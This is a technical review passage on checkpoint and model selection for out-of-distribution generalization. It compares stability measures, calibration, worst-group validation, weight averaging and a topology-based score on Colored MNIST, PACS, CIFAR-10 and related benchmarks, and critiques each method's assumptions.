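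*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups ways of judging a model by whether the evaluator has labelled examples, unlabelled examples or no data from the new environment. Most of the rules below use no data from the new environment, which the survey describes as the hardest case. It also describes model selection as crucial but seldom investigated.

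### Four ways to measure stability

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measure how much a network's features shift between environments. They take the examples with a given label and compare a feature's distribution in two environments by *total variation distance*, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The feature's variation is the largest such distance over all labels and pairs of environments. Averaging over the network's features gives V, and the rule keeps the model with the highest value of

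validation accuracy − r₀V

where r₀ sets how much accuracy one would give up for stability.

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, also compare features between environments, but without separating the examples by label. Their measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions of feature vectors. They keep the checkpoint with the lowest value of

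0.8 × validation cross-entropy + 0.2 × MMD

after discarding those outside the 5th to 50th percentile of validation cross-entropy.

Calibration error is a third measure of stability. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. They do this in each training environment and take the mean. They then select the model with the lowest mean calibration error among those whose validation accuracy exceeds a threshold set by the user.

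*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a fourth rule, PAIR-s, which reuses the penalty from training, such as IRMv1's. PAIR-s multiplies the classification loss and the penalty by separate weights, called preferences. Ideally, each preference is the reciprocal of the loss or penalty value for the desired model. The rule then favours models for which the weighted loss and penalty are nearly equal, so a low classification loss can't make up for a large penalty.

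All four need class labels and environment labels for the validation data. We can calculate the measures for the five checkpoints of the invented run in the previous section, treating the network's output as its only feature:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Feature variation | MMD | IRMv1 penalty | Calibration error | Calibration error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (untrained) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
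| B (colour, 70% confidence) | 85% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C (colour, 85% confidence) | 85% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D (shape, 65% confidence) | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0 |
| E (shape, 75% confidence) | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MMD is zero throughout because half the images in each training environment are red. A colour-based feature therefore has the same overall distribution in both environments, and only its relation to the label differs. Feature variation detects that difference because it compares images with the same label.

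Before recalibration, calibration error misleadingly makes D look less stable than C, because D is underconfident even though it uses shape. Recalibration uses the pooled validation data to fit a function that converts each model's confidence into its actual accuracy. This reduces D's error to zero, but C keeps an error of 0.05 because no single confidence is right in both environments. Wald, Feder and colleagues recalibrate every candidate before comparing them.

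Checkpoint A has a perfect score on every measure, which is why all four rules also use accuracy or loss.

### Results on Colored MNIST

The table gives accuracy in the environment where the link between colour and label is reversed:

| Rule | Candidates | Chosen by validation accuracy | Chosen with the stability measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Average over 12 training methods | 10.2% | 11.4% |
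| Lyu and colleagues | V-REx only | 10.2% | 15.6% |
| PAIR-s | GroupDRO, which minimises the worst environment's loss | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| PAIR-s | Fishr | 9.9% | 22.6% |
| PAIR-s | IRMv1 | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Wald, Feder and colleagues | 300 models from three methods | 11.0% | 65.0% |

The first rule hardly helps, as one would expect from a measure that can't detect reliance on colour alone. Its percentile filter may also make selection worse, because shape-based models have higher cross-entropy than colour-based ones. If more than half the checkpoints use colour, the filter can remove the shape-based ones before the comparison begins.

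PAIR-s does better but is still far below the 65.2% that DomainBed's oracle reached with IRM. It also lowers accuracy when the reversed environment is among the training data. With IRMv1, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 67.4% in one of the two other test environments and from 72.6% to 64.8% in the other. The comparison doesn't include V-REx, which would be the most informative test of Bae and colleagues' rule because its penalty is the square of the spread.

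The calibration rule's 65.0% is by far the best result, but it depends on the accuracy threshold, which Wald, Feder and colleagues set just below 75%. When they required more than 75%, accuracy in the reversed environment dropped sharply towards the 11.0% they got by selecting on validation accuracy alone. This threshold, like the combined rule's ceiling on the mean loss, is easy to set only when one knows how well the stable features predict the label.

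The result of selection also depends on the candidate models. The 300 models came from ERM, IRM and a method that penalises miscalibration during training, with 100 random settings of each, and the pool evidently contained models that used shape. Across the pool, average calibration error had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the new environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. But on the usual version of Colored MNIST, selecting by either measure gave about equally good models except at high accuracy thresholds. Selecting by calibration had a clearer advantage on a version with only 5% of labels flipped, where IRMv1's penalty is known to fail to rule out a predictor that uses colour.

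### Results on photographs

We averaged the published accuracies over test environments and, for the last three rows, over training methods:

| Rule | Dataset | Chosen by validation accuracy | Chosen with the stability measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | PACS | 84.9% | 86.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | OfficeHome | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | VLCS | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| Lyu and colleagues | PACS | 84.4% | 84.0% |
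| Lyu and colleagues | VLCS | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| PAIR-s | Terra Incognita | 45.9% | 45.0% |

Ye and colleagues trained 200 models for each of the 12 test environments. Their rule chose a better model in nine environments, the same model in two and a worse one in the last. Most of the improvement came from art images, where accuracy rose by 3.5 points in PACS and 3.9 in OfficeHome. Without art, the OfficeHome average would barely have moved. Each figure comes from one selected model and has no error bar, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement is luck.

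Lyu and colleagues count the training methods for which their rule wins. On PACS it won for 7 of 12, but the average fell because three methods lost between 2.6 and 4.4 points each. Their results on VLCS are better, with eight wins and gains of up to 3.2 points.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* reports accuracy in the worst test environment, which PAIR-s improved or left unchanged for every method on Terra Incognita. For IRMv1, however, accuracy rose 1.4 points in the worst environment but fell 3.8 points on average across all four camera locations. That trade-off makes sense only if the worst location matters much more than the others. PAIR-s also appears to do well on PACS, but the candidates' accuracies there came from validation data in the test environment, which a real user would not have.

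### How much weight should stability get?

Lyu and colleagues use a theorem to justify including two terms. Let T(Δ) be the smallest discrepancy between the training data and the new environment that any representation can achieve while keeping its classification risk at or below Δ. For a fixed classifier and a convex measure of discrepancy, they prove that T is convex and never rises as Δ grows. Once lowering Δ starts to increase this minimum discrepancy, each further reduction of the same size increases it by at least as much as the one before.

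They interpret this as proof that no model can minimise both quantities, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Allowing more risk only adds representations to choose from, so T can never rise, but it could be flat, and then a single representation may minimise both. The two quantities do conflict on Colored MNIST, but the theorem doesn't show whether they conflict on another dataset. It also doesn't determine the weight of 0.2, which Lyu and colleagues chose by judgement. Weights between 0.1 and 0.3 gave similar results in their experiments, and they leave choosing the weight automatically as an open problem.

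Ye and colleagues do estimate their weight from data. They take the models whose validation accuracy is within ten points of the best and divide the standard deviation of their accuracies by the standard deviation of their variations:

r₀ = SD(accuracy) / SD(V)

This puts the two quantities on the same scale, but it can't separate two distinct kinds of model. On Colored MNIST, a colour-based model has an accuracy of 85% and a variation of 0.10, and a shape-based model has 75% and 0, so the rule selects the shape-based model only if r₀ is above 1. If the candidates are a mixture of these two kinds, in any proportion, the estimate of r₀ is exactly 1 and they tie. The same happens with any two groups where one is more accurate and the other more stable, if the models within each group are identical, because the ratio of the standard deviations equals the ratio of the gaps between the groups.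 Small differences between individual models would then determine the choice.

V can also understate instability because it averages over features. A network that keeps colour in one of 100 features, while the other 99 are stable, has a V of 0.001 instead of 0.10. The theorem behind the rule uses the largest variation over all weighted sums of features, which avoids this problem but is much harder to compute. Ye and colleagues found the average good enough in practice.

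### What the guarantees assume

By that theorem, a model's loss can't rise much in a new environment if its features vary little across the training ones. The theorem relies on an *expansion function* s. If a feature's variation is V in training, it is at most s(V) over all environments. Since s(0) = 0, the theorem assumes that any informative feature that is perfectly stable in training is stable everywhere.

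Ye and colleagues checked this assumption on OfficeHome with about two million features from thousands of networks. Some features that carried little information about the label were almost constant in training but varied a lot elsewhere, so no expansion function held for all of them. When they kept only features above a certain level of informativeness, a suitable function existed. The check required data from the new environment, so it can't be done in advance. They also point out that the assumption fails if colour matches the label perfectly in every training environment and the relation reverses elsewhere.

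Wald, Feder and colleagues proved that, with normally distributed features and a linear classifier, a model calibrated in every training environment ignores the spurious features. This guarantee for the calibration rule requires that the environments differ in a general enough way and that there are more than twice as many environments as spurious features. With five spurious features, it requires at least 11 environments, while Rosenfeld and colleagues needed six for the IRM constraint in a similar setting.

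With fewer environments, these rules can fail on the balanced colour and patch cues described earlier. A network that counts how many cues point to each label behaves identically in both training environments, so every measure in the table above is zero. If it uses the digit's shape when the cues disagree, we calculate an accuracy of 91.5%, compared with 75% for shape alone. Every rule then ranks it above a network that uses only shape, whatever the weight on stability. Feature variation could reveal the network's use of colour and patch only if the two remained in separate features, each with a variation of 0.10.

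### Worst groups and held-out environments

A simpler approach is to measure accuracy alone, on the part of the validation data where a model does worst. Which model scores best depends on how one divides the data. Dividing Colored MNIST by environment still favours a colour-based model, as in the invented run. A shape-based model scores better if one divides the data by label and colour, because it is 75% accurate in all four groups, while a colour-based model gets every image wrong in the groups where colour disagrees with the label.

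Measuring accuracy by group also reveals reliance on the balanced cues. We calculate that the network just described is 65% accurate, across both environments combined, on images whose colour points to the wrong label. It is right on these images only when the patch contradicts the colour and the digit can be read as the correct label. Worst-group accuracy therefore favours models that use shape, even if the person defining the groups knows about the colour but has never noticed the patch.

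Measuring stability across a suspected attribute requires a label for that attribute on every validation image. The training images don't need these labels, and a few hundred validation images might be enough. But someone has to suspect the attribute first. A hospital might record scanner type but overlook the metal tokens in the corners of its X-rays.

Small groups also make the result noisy. If the smallest group has 100 examples and a model's true accuracy there is 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, enough for a checkpoint to rank first by chance. Yu and colleagues note that benchmarks with named groups usually evaluate the worst group, while those built from several data sources usually evaluate the average, so researchers using the two kinds of benchmark have tended to tune their models for different goals.

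Holding out a whole environment for validation requires no attribute labels, only enough environments to spare one. It did worse than pooled validation in DomainBed, which held out each environment in turn, but some widely used benchmarks have a fixed validation environment. In a standard version of Camelyon17, developers train on three hospitals, validate on a fourth and test on a fifth. For a collection of satellite images, they train on 2002–2013, validate on 2013–2016 and test on 2016–2018. Validating on later years seems sensible when the shift is gradual, because the validation data have already shifted partway toward the test data. Hospitals have no such order, so the fourth may be no more like the fifth than the first three are.

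Published results don't show which arrangement works better on Camelyon17. With the standard split, *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* lists ERM at 70.3% in the fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Wald, Feder and colleagues used all four other hospitals for both training and validation, and their ERM models averaged 66.7% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. The two results differ in training data as well as validation data, and the 3.6-point gap between them is smaller than either standard deviation.

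### Unstable checkpoints and weight averaging

Arpit, Wang and colleagues reported in *Ensemble of Averages* that accuracy in a new environment also swung widely between checkpoints of a single training run, even on data where validation accuracy was fairly steady. If neighbouring checkpoints differ this much for reasons that the validation data don't reflect, any rule that picks a single checkpoint, including one based on the spread, picks partly by chance.

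Their remedy is to average the network's weights during training and use the averaged network. They found that this improved accuracy in new environments and made validation accuracy more reliable for ranking models. The ensemble in the title combines the predictions of several averaged networks from separate runs. SWAD, a method by Cha, Chun and colleagues, averages the weights from every training step between the point where the validation loss stops falling and the point where it has clearly begun to rise. Neither method needs environment labels to average the weights.

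Averaging smooths out differences between checkpoints but keeps whatever they have in common. In the invented run, validation loss is lowest at C, so SWAD's window would lie around C and the averaged network would use colour. A longer window wouldn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the network's log-odds are a weighted sum of colour and shape. C has a weight of 1.73 on colour and none on shape, and E has 1.10 on shape and none on colour. Their average has 0.87 on colour and 0.55 on shape, so it follows colour whenever the two disagree and is still only 10% accurate in the reversed environment. By our calculation, E would have to make up more than 61% of the average for the network to follow shape instead.

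Weight averaging therefore suits a run whose checkpoints scatter around a good solution. It could also be combined with the spread rule by averaging only checkpoints whose spread of validation losses is within the limit, though we haven't seen this tested.

### Choosing a checkpoint from a single environment

Recent work has tried to rank checkpoints without environment labels. Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, use only labelled validation data from the training distribution. They look at the network's internal features for 100 examples of each class, and link two examples if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours. From the resulting graphs they compute three quantities:

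- T measures global complexity. It is the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that encodes the links.
- κ is the average curvature of the links, which is higher when the neighbourhoods of two linked examples lie close together.
- Ω summarises loops and disconnected pieces.

After standardising each quantity across the checkpoints, they calculate

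score = w₁T − w₂κ + w₃Ω + w₄|T + κ| + w₅Ω|T + κ|

and keep the checkpoint with the lowest score. None of the weights may be negative. To fit them, Hazratian and colleagues require that the score barely change when they rotate the features or add slight noise, and that it get worse when they shuffle the labels or the features.

The main test used 21 checkpoints from one network trained on CIFAR-10. The score had a rank correlation of −0.945 with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, and it picked the most accurate checkpoint, at 89.75%. T alone picked the same checkpoint, with a correlation of −0.913. The published comparison omits the most important baseline here, plain validation accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 checkpoints fall almost exactly on a line relating validation accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, so choosing by validation accuracy would probably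 have worked about as well.

A second test used blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. The score picked a checkpoint within half a percentage point of the best at every level. Hazratian and colleagues also report a 22-point loss in accuracy when they no longer required stability under rotation and noise, and conclude that this part of the method is critical, but the loss looks like an artefact. They pooled the five levels into 105 combinations of checkpoint and severity, although a score based only on uncorrupted images can't depend on severity. The 92.536% accuracy they use for comparison comes from the lowest severity. The reduced method's 70.546% exactly matches the accuracy of the full method's chosen checkpoint at the highest severity, so both versions probably picked the same checkpoint.

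Training progress inflates correlations of this kind, because almost anything that changes steadily during a run will correlate with accuracy. Hazratian and colleagues examined this in networks that classify scientific papers by subject and are tested on papers from later years. One summary of the disconnected pieces had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, but −0.29 after they adjusted for epoch and validation accuracy. The same adjustment reduced the correlation for a summary of the loops from 0.94 to 0.37. Some information may remain after the adjustment, but much less than the raw correlations suggest, and the evidence comes from only two training runs.

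The experiment that came closest to testing reliance on a spurious correlation used five language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its test set, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which superficial cues such as shared words lead to the wrong answer. Many of the graph measures correlated closely with accuracy on ordinary sentences, but more weakly and sometimes inconsistently with accuracy on HANS. They correlated strongly with the gap between the two accuracies, but five models are too few to establish a reliable correlation.

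Hazratian and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't predict a shift that leaves no trace in the features of the training data. Pooling the training environments of Colored MNIST creates such a case, because nothing in the pooled data shows that colour is less reliable than shape.
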